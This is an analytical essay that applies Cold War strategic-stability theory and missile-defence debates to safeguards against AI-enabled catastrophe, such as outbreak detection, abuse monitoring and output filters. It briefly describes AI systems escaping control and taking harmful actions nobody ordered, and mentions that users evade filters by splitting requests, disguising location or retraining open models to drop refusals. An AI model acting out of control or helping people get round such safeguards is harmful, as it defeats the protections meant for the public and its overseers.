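# Do partial safeguards against AI-enabled catastrophe destabilise relations between rival states?

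## What do strategic stability and partial safeguards mean?

Strategic stability, a term from nuclear strategy, is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first or to build arms in response to each other. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s, when both superpowers were learning that even a large nuclear force could be easy to destroy on the ground. A partial safeguard lowers the chance or the harm of an AI-enabled catastrophe without eliminating the risk. Such catastrophes include engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks and AI systems acting out of control. Governments and AI companies are now building safeguards against all of these.

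During the Cold War, many strategists held that a limited missile defence could make nuclear war more likely, because the side that had it might think it could attack and survive the retaliation. It is an open question whether partial safeguards against AI-enabled catastrophe could also destabilise relations between rival states. No study appears to have measured this effect directly, so most of the argument relies on an analogy with nuclear weapons, and the strength of that analogy depends on how well its terms are defined.

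### Stability in a crisis and in arms building

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin open *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) by saying that the worst feature of the strategic weapons of their day was the enormous advantage those weapons might give to whichever side started a war. Schelling repeats the line in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's essay collection *Strategic Stability* (2013) and credits the point to Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

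Wohlstetter had studied the overseas bases to which American bombers would fly in a crisis, and calculated that 120 atomic bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers waiting there. In 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had 120, but the American lead protected the country less than it seemed to, because preparing for war meant moving bombers to bases within Soviet reach. A Soviet leader who feared an American attack therefore had a reason to strike the bases early, which gave an American commander who knew this a reason to get the bombers into the air early.

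Schelling argued in 1958 that two equal arsenals are still unstable if each side could strike first and destroy the other's ability to retaliate. Stability depends on both sides having a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in reply. Schelling wanted the Soviet Union to be as confident of having this capability as the United States was.

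First-strike stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns crises. It exists when neither side expects to do much better by attacking first than by being attacked. Glenn Kent and David Thaler gave a fuller definition at the end of the Cold War, which Colby and Gerson include in their volume. Under this definition, neither leader thinks the other is under pressure to strike first, and neither sees an advantage in striking first to avoid the worse outcome of being struck.

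Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader expects harm of 60 from a war that her own side starts, harm of 100 from a war that the enemy starts, and no harm if peace holds. If p is the chance that the enemy attacks if she waits, the expected harm from waiting is 100p, so striking first looks better once p passes 0.6. If the enemy's forces were harder to destroy, so that she expected harm of 95 from starting the war, striking first would make sense only if she were more than 95 per cent sure of an attack. But p depends on what the enemy leader thinks, and he is making the same calculation about her. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

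James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment thinks that Cold War analysts relied too heavily on calculations of this kind. They modelled silos, missile accuracy and interceptors because these were easy to quantify, and they neglected emotion, bad advice and misperception. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) therefore uses "first-strike stability" for the technical part and "crisis stability" for the whole, and treats the first as necessary but not sufficient for the second. His criticism of the models is fair, but the older term is still usable because Kent and Thaler's wording already depends on what leaders perceive.

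Strategic stability also covers arms building. A relationship is stable in this sense when neither side has an incentive to add to its forces out of fear of the other's. Acton argues that arms building driven by such fear is the same phenomenon as instability in a crisis, but happens more slowly. A frightened state can launch within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, redeploy existing weapons within months or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. According to Acton, this news was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba.

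Khrushchev's fear for his own forces led to a deployment that frightened Washington. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, even if none of them is an aggressor.

This two-part definition is the narrowest in use. Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense in the New START arms control talks, listed two looser ones: the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and a world in which states enjoy harmonious relations. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), which compares how different countries understand the term, still uses the narrow definition as its baseline. That definition is close to a joint statement by the Soviet Union and the United States. But Acton reported in 2013 that Chinese writers often treat balance and symmetry as part of the concept, and so doubt that it fits a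 relationship as unequal as the one between China and the United States.

Others doubt that stability should be the goal. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, compares *Strategy and Arms Control* with a memo that Schelling sent to President Kennedy in 1961, around the time of the book. The memo recommended planning for "a war of nerve" over Berlin, with nuclear weapons used to signal resolve. A state that wants to coerce a rival can gain from a little instability, and the United States often wanted to coerce rivals because it had distant allies to protect.

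Critics also argue that wars start over politics and hardly ever because one side's missiles looked vulnerable. Acton grants this, but replies that when relations have already broken down, it is much better if nobody feels pressure to strike first. The claim that AI safeguards might destabilise relations is similarly modest, because safeguards could make a quarrel more dangerous without having started it.

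*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the same journal, holds that the concept can in principle apply outside the nuclear field. However, the article mostly discusses military uses of AI, such as algorithms that watch for missile launches, sensors that track submarines, and uncrewed bombers. It gives reasons to expect both more danger and less, and acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet. Chatbot filters and teams that contain outbreaks are different from these military systems, so applying the concept to them requires a further inference.

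### Two kinds of strike and two kinds of deterrence

A state strikes pre-emptively when it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively when it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. The standard example of pre-emption is Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai desert. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osiraq nuclear facility was preventive, because no Iraqi attack was imminent. The distinction can be hard to apply, and *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* questions whether even the 1967 war was pre-emptive.

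Governments have still taken the distinction between preventive war and pre-emption seriously. In 1954 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff brought President Eisenhower a study that recommended considering "deliberately precipitating" a war with the Soviet Union while the balance was still favourable. Eisenhower's formal policy rejected preventive war, but he kept the option of pre-emption and told his advisers that the bombers should take off as soon as word came of hostile Soviet action. Preventive war responds to a fear that the balance will worsen over years, while pre-emption responds to signs of an attack within hours. A safeguard might affect either fear. A rival could worry about the long-term balance if a country slowly becomes harder to hurt, or about an imminent attack if that country suddenly puts its emergency teams on alert.

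Deterrence also comes in two forms. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening damaging retaliation, and a missile submarine that can survive a first strike is one of the purest examples. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. In *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan compares denial to securing a car. If the car has a camera, an anti-theft device and nothing valuable on the seat, a thief will probably try another one.

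The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) distinguishes between using soldiers on a border for denial and using them as a tripwire. A tripwire is a small force placed in harm's way so that an attack on it will set off retaliation. A denial force must be able to defeat the attacker, or hurt him badly, by itself.

By this test, most safeguards against AI-enabled catastrophe work by denial, if they deter at all. An attacker gains little from starting an epidemic that doctors can stop in a week. Such protection threatens nobody directly, which is a large part of why it seems odd to call it destabilising. But missile interceptors have been called destabilising, and they don't threaten anybody directly either.

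### What the safeguards do

A detection system looks for signs of an AI-enabled attack or of misuse, for example through outbreak surveillance or by monitoring how models are used. A response team is a standing group that contains an incident and limits its harm. An output filter is software that blocks dangerous answers or actions from an AI model.

Much of the current work on safeguards is about biology. In August 2026 RAND published nine measures against biological attacks that use AI. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the measures would manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Axios that the threat calls for a layered system of approaches that reinforce each other. Such a system makes sense only if each measure alone would miss some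 attacks.

A current example of detection is the abuse monitoring that some AI developers include in their safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, the developer looks at a user's behaviour over time, such as repeated probing for sensitive information or repeated attempts to get round the filters. It can therefore catch a person whose questions each seem harmless. It is hard to distinguish abuse from ordinary research without intruding on users' privacy, and a developer can monitor only its own service.

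Outside the AI companies, firms that make DNA to order can check each order against databases of dangerous sequences. The same firm can then both notice a dangerous order and withhold the DNA, so the three jobs do not always belong to separate organisations.

For response, RAND's plan relies on public health preparedness, which it also counts as a deterrent because an attacker gains less from a disease that will not spread far. Many governments have computer emergency response teams that do a similar job after cyberattacks. But response does not prevent the first wave of harm, and it does little to deter an attacker who would be satisfied with a small outbreak or who does not believe the response will work.

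A well-known output filter is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025. These are additional AI models trained on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They read the main model's inputs and outputs and estimate the probability that the material is harmful, so that the system can block it. Filters in general miss some harmful requests, especially when a user splits them into innocent-looking steps, and block some legitimate ones. A blunter method is to restrict access to a capability altogether, as Anthropic does with protein design in its most capable model.

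### Where a catastrophe could come from

AI-enabled catastrophe has three possible sources, and a safeguard can work well against one but badly against another. A state might attack using its own scientists, computers and perhaps models. A non-state group or an individual might misuse a model that someone else built. Axios reports that RAND's biological work covers actors ranging from lone wolves to state-backed ones. Finally, developers or operators might lose control of an AI system, which then takes harmful actions that nobody ordered and nobody can readily stop. The Frontier Model Forum's list concerns deliberate misuse, so applying it to loss of control requires inference.

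The entries below follow from what each safeguard does. They are reasoning, with no experiment behind them.

| | Attack by a state | Misuse by a non-state group | Loss of control over an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection system | Notices the outbreak or intrusion; sees little of the preparation | Notices the attack, and often suspicious use of a monitored model beforehand | Notices odd behaviour if somebody monitors the system |
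| Response team | Contains the harm, up to its capacity | Contains the harm, up to its capacity | Isolates the system and repairs the damage, if it arrives in time |
| Output filter | Little effect on a state that runs its own models | Withholds help from users of the filtered model | Blocks some dangerous actions by the filtered system |

The output filter is weakest against states. Some developers block users in sanctioned countries, partly to keep out states that may be pursuing illegal bioweapons, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that users can get round these blocks by disguising their location. A government with a strong model of its own doesn't need to use a filtered one. So a rival's military planners have little reason to care whether an American chatbot refuses to discuss viruses.

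Rival states have more reason to care about detection and response. A laboratory that identifies a new pathogen does the same work whether a cult or an army released it, and medical teams treat the patients the same way. A government that buys protection against terrorists therefore also gets some protection against other governments, whether or not it intended to.

### The puzzle

Schelling and Halperin gave arms control three aims, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019): to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the scope and violence of a war that happens anyway. The first two correspond closely to the two parts of strategic stability. Safeguards against catastrophe serve the third. When only one side has the protection, the third aim comes close to what strategists call damage limitation, or reducing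 the harm an enemy's retaliation can do, which may make the other two aims harder to achieve.

The invented numbers from earlier show how. The leader expected harm of 60 if she started the war and 100 if the enemy did. Suppose the enemy's weapons include engineered disease, and her country now has outbreak teams, built to deal with terrorism, that can prevent 30 units of harm in either case. The figures fall to 30 and 70, and striking first looks better once the chance of an enemy attack passes about 43 per cent, rather than 60. The teams reduce the harm she expects whoever starts the war, but they also weaken her reason to wait.

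The result depends on what the outbreak teams can do. If they halved the harm in both cases, the figures would be 30 and 50 and the threshold would stay at 60 per cent. If the enemy would respond with nuclear missiles, the teams would barely change either figure. Whether a safeguard is destabilising therefore depends on what it can do and which weapons it faces, and cannot be judged from its peaceful purpose alone.

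Schelling made much the same point about military hardware in his 1960 essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which the journal *Dædalus* reprinted in 2005. He argued that it takes a good deal of analysis to tell whether a device makes war more or less likely, and that the analysis goes out of date quickly. A satellite that seems to make war less likely because it gives warning may turn out a year later to help a surprise attacker find targets. But he also pointed out that enemies share an interest in not being drawn or panicked into war by a third party. A safeguard benefits both governments if it stops a terrorist attack that each might have blamed on the other.

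The case that safeguards raise the danger rests on four mechanisms, and the evidence for them comes mostly from nuclear history:

- Readiness to strike: a state that expects its safeguards to blunt the enemy's reply may decide that it could start a war and bear the result, which was the charge against missile defence.
- A closing window: a rival that watches the protection go up may attack before it is complete, from a fear close to the one behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.
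- Misreading: the sensors, stockpiles and drills of a country that is guarding against terrorists can look like those of a country that plans to attack and then ride out the reply.
- Greater risk-taking: a government that feels protected may press harder in a dispute, or take more chances with AI itself, than it otherwise would.

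## Why were limited missile defences judged destabilising?

Critics argued that limited missile defences protect a country much better against a weakened retaliation than against a full attack. In a hypothetical case, two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one also has interceptors that can stop 100 warheads. If the undefended side attacks first, the interceptors stop only a tenth of its warheads, and the remaining 900 ruin the country. But if the defended side attacks first and destroys 850 warheads on the ground, its rival can retaliate with only 150. The interceptors stop 100 of these, or two-thirds, and 50 arrive.

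A limited defence increases what the defended side gains by striking first. Its rival can see this, and can see that its own warheads would achieve much more in a full first strike than in retaliation with whatever survived an attack. So the rival also has a reason to fire early in a crisis, even though it has no interceptors. If both sides have interceptors, each has both reasons to strike first. Limited defences therefore increase the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

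This argument fails if most of the weapons can survive an attack. Had the first strike destroyed only 100 of the 1,000 warheads, 800 of the remaining 900 would have got past the interceptors, and the retaliation would have been unbearable. The argument, which strategists developed about missiles rather than AI, therefore applies only when a state combines a defence of its cities with the ability to destroy much of its enemy's force before launch.

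### A measure of the incentive to go first

Kent and Thaler, whose definition of first-strike stability is the standard one, also helped develop a way to measure it. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared how badly a country would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy strike. The paper found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of the day. It also found that merely cutting the number of weapons did little for stability and could harm it, because the types of weapon and their basing mattered more.

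The physicist Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory later wrote the formula out. As Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, sets it up, a war costs each side the damage it suffers plus something for the damage it wanted to inflict and did not:

C = damage to self + λ × (1 − damage to enemy)

Both kinds of damage range from 0 (none) to 1 (everything of value destroyed). The weight λ is how much a leader values hurting the enemy relative to protecting her own country, and Canavan treats it as a measure of aggressiveness. He also divides each cost by 1 + λ, but this divisor cancels out of the index.

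The index is calculated by dividing each side's cost if it strikes first by its cost if it strikes second, then multiplying the two ratios. An index close to 1 means that striking first hardly helps either side, while one close to 0 means that both sides would do far better by striking first.

The table gives an invented example with two identical rivals and λ = 0.3.

| | No defence | Partial defence | Near-perfect defence |
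|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the side that strikes first | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Damage to the side that strikes second | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Cost of striking first | 0.865 | 0.430 | 0.305 |
| Cost of striking second | 0.995 | 1.080 | 0.344 |
| Each side's ratio | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Index | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

In the middle column, the side that strikes first suffers damage of 0.40 and leaves 0.10 of the enemy's value undamaged, so its cost is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.43. The side that strikes second suffers damage of 0.90 and leaves 0.60 undamaged, so its cost is 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 1.08. The ratio of the first cost to the second is 0.40 for each side, and the product of the two sides' ratios is 0.16.

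The argument is that stability is lowest at intermediate levels of defence. With no defence, both sides lose nearly everything whoever strikes first, and with a near-perfect defence, neither loses much. A partial defence can cope with retaliation from a side already weakened by a first strike, but not with a full attack, so the losses depend heavily on who strikes first. A strategist could therefore favour a perfect defence, or none, and still oppose a partial one.

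The index for near-perfect defence is less reliable than it looks. Canavan concedes that adding harm to oneself and harm to an enemy is awkward, since different people bear them, but defends it partly on the ground that the results don't depend much on the weight, λ. That is true of the first two columns, but if λ is zero, so that leaders care only about their own losses, the index for near-perfect defence falls from 0.79 to 0.16. Because the index is a ratio, it also makes the step from 0.02 to 0.05 look serious, although hardly anything is at stake. A useful check is the difference between the two costs, which is 0.13 with no defence, 0.65 with a partial one and 0.04 with a near-perfect one, so the danger is still greatest with a partial defence.

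Nor does a low index mean that anybody wants a war. By the same formula, peace costs 0.30, because the leader suffers nothing and inflicts nothing. Even with a partial defence, attacking costs her 0.43. But the partial defence lowers the chance of an enemy attack at which striking first looks better, from about 81 per cent to about 17 per cent. (With near-perfect defences the threshold is lower still, at about 11 per cent, but she risks very little by guessing wrong.)

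Canavan adds another restraint: a leader can't be sure of striking first. In one of his cases, with equal forces and no defences, a side's loss is 0.33 if it strikes first, 0.38 if it does nothing and 0.74 if it is the victim of a first strike. On those figures, a side gains from starting a confrontation only if it has at least an 88 per cent chance of firing first.

Paul Davis of RAND made the same complaint about such calculations more than twenty years before Acton. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) started from short fictional scenarios in which a leader plausibly orders a first strike, then checked their logic against research on human error. Most of the paths to a first strike involved desperation and fatalism, with a leader deciding that total war was coming anyway or that going first was the country's only chance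 of survival.

Even so, limited defences remain destabilising. Davis wanted people in government to be constantly reminded that even a first strike could not limit the damage in a general nuclear war, because a leader who believes this sees less to lose by waiting. A partial defence makes this harder to believe by giving a desperate leader hope of limiting the damage, whether or not the interceptors would work.

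### From the ABM Treaty to limited defence

In the 1960s the problem seemed to be more about cost. The Pentagon asked Kent, then an Air Force general, to compare all the ways of limiting damage from a nuclear attack, from interceptors to fallout shelters. He concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such protection by enlarging its attack, and that this would cost less than the protection did.

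Kent (2008), in *Thinking About America's Defense*, gives a simplified example with 200 million people living in 1,600 target areas. Without a defence, 400 missiles could destroy areas holding half the population. A well-planned defence would raise the number of missiles needed to 1,000. But if each missile carried nine decoys that the radar could not tell from the warhead, the defender would need around 11,000 interceptors, which the attacker could offset with 600 more missiles.

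This result helped shift American policy from limiting damage to keeping a secure second-strike capability. It also helped lead to arms control. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to severely limit their defences against long-range missiles. The treaty allowed the United States 100 interceptors at one site in North Dakota.

President Reagan challenged this settlement in March 1983, when he proposed a defence that would protect the whole country. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), revived interest in the stability calculations, because even a successful shield would be partial for years before it was complete, and those years correspond to the dip in the table.

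RAND's first answer, in Kent and DeValk's *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* (1986), was that the superpowers could reach Reagan's goal without passing through a period in which either had a great incentive to strike, provided the defences themselves were highly survivable. A stable transition became less likely if an attacker could knock out the interceptors, or if both sides kept building weapons that could destroy hardened targets while leaving their own forces unprotected.

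By 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing and Iraq had fired Scud missiles in the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme towards defending against limited strikes "whatever their source". Officials were mainly concerned about an accidental or unauthorised launch from the former Soviet Union and a deliberate attack by a smaller power. Congress asked for a defence that was highly effective against these threats but small enough not to call strategic stability into question. The physicist Steve Fetter doubted that anyone could build a defence that met both requirements.

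### Fetter's calculation

Fetter (1994), in *Strategic Defenses*, considered two attacks that a limited defence would have to stop. In the first, ten single-warhead missiles were launched together from one place on land. In the second, which was harder to stop, a rogue submarine commander fired twenty missiles carrying 100 warheads. Fetter assumed that the defence would have to stop 99 per cent of the warheads, because New York, Chicago and Washington might be lost if ten of the 100 got through.

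He thought the smallest system that could do this would have about 1,000 interceptors in orbit and 500 on the ground. The orbiting interceptors would attack missiles soon after launch, and the ground-based ones would attack the warheads that got past. If each layer stopped 90 per cent of its targets, one warhead in a hundred would get through both.

Fetter argued that a limited missile defence able to stop 100 warheads fired from one submarine could stop far more than 100 in a retaliatory strike. It could therefore threaten a country with thousands of warheads more than the figure of 100 suggests.

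Part of the reason is that a space-based defence can stop more missiles when they are launched from many places than from one. At any moment, most orbiting interceptors are out of range of any one launch site, so the defender needs a large constellation to stop even ten missiles from a single point. A retaliation from bases all over Russia would bring many of the other interceptors into range. Fetter calculated that they could then engage 54 land-based missiles instead of ten, and destroy about 50.

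Timing has a similar effect at sea. An attacker can plan a simultaneous launch, but a country that has just suffered a nuclear attack probably can't. Its submarines would fire over a longer period, giving more interceptors time to come into range. If the retaliation took twice as long as one submarine's launch, the defence could engage 76 missiles from each patrol area instead of the twenty its designers had planned for. Across two patrol areas, it would destroy about 136 missiles.

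Finally, the defence can destroy more warheads in a large attack than in a small one, because every interceptor has a target. In an attack of 100 warheads, the second layer engages only the ten or so that the first has missed, and the two layers destroy 99 in total. In an attack of many hundreds, both layers are fully used and together destroy 180. The gap is wider if the interceptors are poor and the defender has to send three at each warhead in a small attack, since in a large attack each of the three can be aimed at a different warhead. On Fetter's figures, a system designed to destroy 99 warheads out of 100 could then destroy 320 out of 600.

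He combined these effects to estimate the outcome of a surprise attack in peacetime, when many submarines are in port and bombers are not ready to take off. About 830 Russian warheads would survive an American first strike, and fewer than 30 of them would get through the American defence. If Russia struck first, about 1,100 American warheads would survive and about 130 would get through. Either country's retaliation could kill 60 to 100 million people if neither had defences, but with defences in place, Russia's could kill 5 to 10 million if Russia aimed at the most densely populated American cities.

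These figures do not mean that anyone could have attacked safely. No sane leader would accept 5 million deaths to remove a rival in peacetime, and Fetter noted that most analysts thought an attack without a preceding crisis implausible. In a crisis, with forces on alert, Russian retaliation could kill 50 to 100 million people despite the defence.

Fetter's case rests more on how the victim would respond to the calculation. Military planners tend to assume that their own weapons will work badly and the enemy's will work well. A Russian planner who did so would want more warheads, or more of them ready to fire at short notice. Either step would raise the chance of an accidental or unauthorised launch, one of the dangers the defence was meant to counter.

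The problem also grows as arsenals shrink. If each side had only 1,000 warheads, a few dozen at best would survive a first strike and get through the attacker's defence. With 500 each, there might be no retaliation at all. Fetter concluded that limited defences and deeper cuts in nuclear weapons were incompatible.

Several of Fetter's assumptions are open to challenge. He gave both layers a 90 per cent success rate, which he called highly ambitious, and his figures do not account for decoys that might defeat the defences. The victim could also aim its whole retaliation at one or two regions and exhaust the interceptors there. Fetter replied that planners would be unlikely to rely on such a plan for deterrence. That seems right, but it means part of the instability comes from the planners' caution rather than the physical balance.

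### How limited is limited enough?

Not everyone accepted that a limited defence had to be destabilising. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) applied their method to the American plans and found that nationwide defences generally erode first-strike stability when they compete with the other superpower's missiles. But they also found that some level of defence might handle accidents, unauthorised launches and attacks by third countries without undermining stability. The first phase of SDI seemed to exceed that level.

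This finding is important because it shifts the dispute from whether missile defences are destabilising in principle to how large they can be before they destabilise. *Strategic Defense Issues for the 1990s* (Quinlivan, Donohue and Harshberger, 1990), another RAND report from that year, likewise suggested that limited defences might protect the United States against smaller nuclear powers. On this view, a small enough defence sits near the left-hand column of the table, because it stops a handful of warheads but barely weakens a superpower's retaliation.

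Fetter accepted that an extremely small defence of territory would not threaten stability, but he argued that it would be ineffective. The 100 interceptors that the ABM Treaty allowed would have left most Americans unprotected, because radars in North Dakota could not track missiles on many of the possible flight paths and the interceptors could not reach missiles fired at the coasts from submarines.

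So the disagreement depends heavily on how much of an attack the defence must stop. Fetter admitted that a system meant to stop only half or three-quarters of a small attack would need fewer interceptors and would worry Russia less. He dismissed such a system because voters would consider the loss of even one city a failure. A government content to save only some of the cities under attack could build a smaller defence, which might stay under Kent and Thaler's threshold.

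The threshold also depends on whether the victim has bombers as well as missiles. Kent and Thaler thought that effective bombers would be critical to any shift from offence to defence, since aircraft do not have to get past missile interceptors. In Fetter's crisis case, bombers carried more than half of the explosive power that got through. Bombers help stability only while air defences stay weak, however, and Fetter feared that a country with a working missile shield would be tempted to strengthen its air defences too.

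### The case for defending anyway

Others blamed instability in a crisis on the absence of defences. During the Cold War, the Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* argued that when both sides have only offensive weapons, a balance that looks calm in peacetime can turn into panic, because each side fears losing its forces if it waits. Interceptors that protected those forces would make waiting safer.

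The logic is sound for a defence of missile silos. Fetter thought that defences which protect military forces against short-range missiles posed no threat to stability. But his calculation suggests that a limited nationwide system would be bad at protecting silos. If Russia aimed 500 missiles at 500 American silos, the orbiting interceptors would destroy only about 50 of them, and warheads from submarines could use up the ground-based interceptors beforehand. The system would therefore be much more effective against retaliation than against a first strike, which would be destabilising.

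Keith Payne of the National Institute for Public Policy makes the fullest recent case against the old view in *Redefining “Stability” for the New Post-Cold War Era* (Payne, 2021). He describes that view as a belief that peace between nuclear powers depends on leaving both societies open to destruction, and argues that it was already a doubtful basis for policy when the United States had one main opponent. The United States now faces several, with different aims and worldviews, and some of them threaten limited nuclear strikes to coerce their neighbours. Payne doubts that the prospect of retaliation will restrain all of them every time.

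Payne also points out that American policy moved away from this doctrine. From the mid-1970s, official policy treated some weapons as necessary for deterrence even though they were destabilising under the doctrine. By the mid-1980s, the United States had openly dropped the threat to destroy Soviet society, which officials of both parties had come to see as immoral and not very credible. Payne thinks that some level of missile defence may now be essential, and that critics call it destabilising out of habit.

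Payne argues persuasively that vulnerability does not guarantee peace. If deterrence fails, a country with no defence will lose lives that a defence could have saved. But the argument that limited defences are destabilising assumes only that some defences increase the advantage of striking first, not that vulnerability reliably prevents war. A leader with an unusual worldview can see that advantage as well as anyone else. Payne's case is strongest for small arsenals. Against a state with a few missiles, a modest defence may be close to near-perfect, and the gain from striking first is then small.

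Interceptors built to stop one state's missiles can also be used against another's. The same system might stop nearly all of North Korea's missiles, but it would stop only some of those from a medium-sized arsenal and very few in a full Russian attack. *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Glaser and Fetter, 2001) examined the Clinton administration's plan for a limited defence. The plan was a response to North Korea, which had flown a three-stage missile over Japan in 1998, but it posed a larger and more immediate challenge to China than to Russia, because China then had only about 20 missiles that could cross the Pacific, each with one warhead.

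Glaser and Fetter put the cost of a limited missile defence at $60 billion, less than 2 per cent of the defence budget during the years of deployment, and thought this not unreasonable as insurance against an unlikely disaster. But they expected the benefits to be small and possibly negative. The United States could already deter North Korea with its conventional and nuclear forces, and a defence would give American leaders little more freedom to act abroad because they could not be sure it would protect their cities.

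Glaser and Fetter judged that the system under development had little chance of working, because a country able to build a long-range missile could also build countermeasures. They expected Russia to worry less about the first interceptors than about the larger numbers that might follow. If Russia responded by making its missiles quicker to launch, the risk of an accidental launch would rise, and the American system was unlikely to protect against one. They therefore argued that the United States should go ahead only if it made a serious effort to reassure Russia and China. They discussed treaty limits and other ways to do this, some of which are also relevant to how states might limit AI safeguards.

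### After the ABM Treaty

The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and began deploying a limited missile defence. In 2018 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, announced several new delivery systems and presented them as a response to both. China has also been expanding its arsenal.

It is hard to tell how far the defences caused this. War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* says that they gave both countries a powerful incentive to develop weapons that could evade interceptors, which fits the prediction about arms building. But governments also have reasons to exaggerate how far others have provoked them, and Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, still describes China's motives for its expansion as uncertain. There is also little evidence about the other half of the theory, because no nuclear power's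 leaders have visibly considered a first strike during a crisis on account of the American interceptors.

The dispute has returned on a much larger scale with Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The order covers ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, hypersonic weapons and drones from any opponent, including Russia and China. It also calls for better ways to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch. To a Russian or Chinese planner, this is the combination central to the old argument, in which an attack destroys some of the missiles on the ground and interceptors shoot down the rest.

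The Pentagon has so far scheduled a more modest system. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, the first phase will connect and upgrade existing systems to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike on America's leaders. A second phase, due in 2035, would add technology that is not yet ready. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, estimates the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that fully meets the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

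Much of that difference comes from the interceptors in space. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, citing Bloomberg, reports that these alone could cost more than $700 billion, and that Guetlein will drop them if he cannot get them at an acceptable price. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, are sceptical of the programme. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* reports with approval that Senate appropriators had already cut fiscal 2027 funding from the $17.5 billion requested to $9.4 billion.

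In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, published in October 2026, the physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego argue that the full plan would not work at any price. According to the companion piece in War on the Rocks, rivals would react even if the defence would not work, because they respond to what it might become, and a budget in the hundreds of billions of dollars is reason enough for them to prepare. Glaser and Fetter made much the same point about Russia in 2001.

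Rivals are likely to respond in familiar ways, by building more missiles, putting more warheads on each one, and developing weapons that go around the shield or attack its satellites. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, so Russia is now free to put more warheads on its existing missiles. Perry World House blames the failure to extend the treaty on the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up, which suggests that an arms competition was already under way before Golden Dome.

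The first phase may be the least dangerous part of the plan. A country whose leaders can survive a surprise attack does not have to fire in a hurry, and an enemy gains less by trying to kill them, so protecting the chain of command should strengthen deterrence, much as protecting missile silos does. Interceptors in orbit, by contrast, would have to hit missiles within minutes of launch, which leaves little time for a human decision. War on the Rocks warns that crises would become faster, more automated and more prone to error. Russian and Chinese planners have to decide now what to build for the 2030s, and they are planning against an order that still covers all of their missiles.

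## Would protection against AI-enabled attack make a state readier to strike first?

Missile interceptors made a first strike more tempting because the strike would weaken the retaliation they had to stop. A safeguard against AI-enabled catastrophe can tempt a government in the same way only if it reduces the harm a rival could do in retaliation. This is an inference from the missile debate.

### Which safeguards would weaken a reply?

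Output filters would not make a state readier to strike first, because a rival government preparing its retaliation would use its own scientists and models. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory describe the guardrails on AI models as brittle and point out that the United States cannot control what other countries release. They discuss this as a problem of dangerous abilities spreading to small groups, but a government can get round a filter even more easily.

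A filter would hardly constrain Russian retaliation either, even though Russia lacks a strong AI industry. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, expects the Russian armed forces to use open-source models several years behind the frontier, because relying on another country's AI would be a serious security risk. Anyone who can download such a model's parameters can also retrain it to drop its refusals.

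Outbreak detection and fast medical countermeasures could meet the condition. If a rival's retaliation included an engineered disease, detecting it days earlier and making a vaccine quickly would save lives. Generous and colleagues compare a system of rapid countermeasures to traditional civil defence. They suggest it for a world in which many people can make biological agents, but note that governments have been very reluctant to pay in advance for protection against threats that may never appear.

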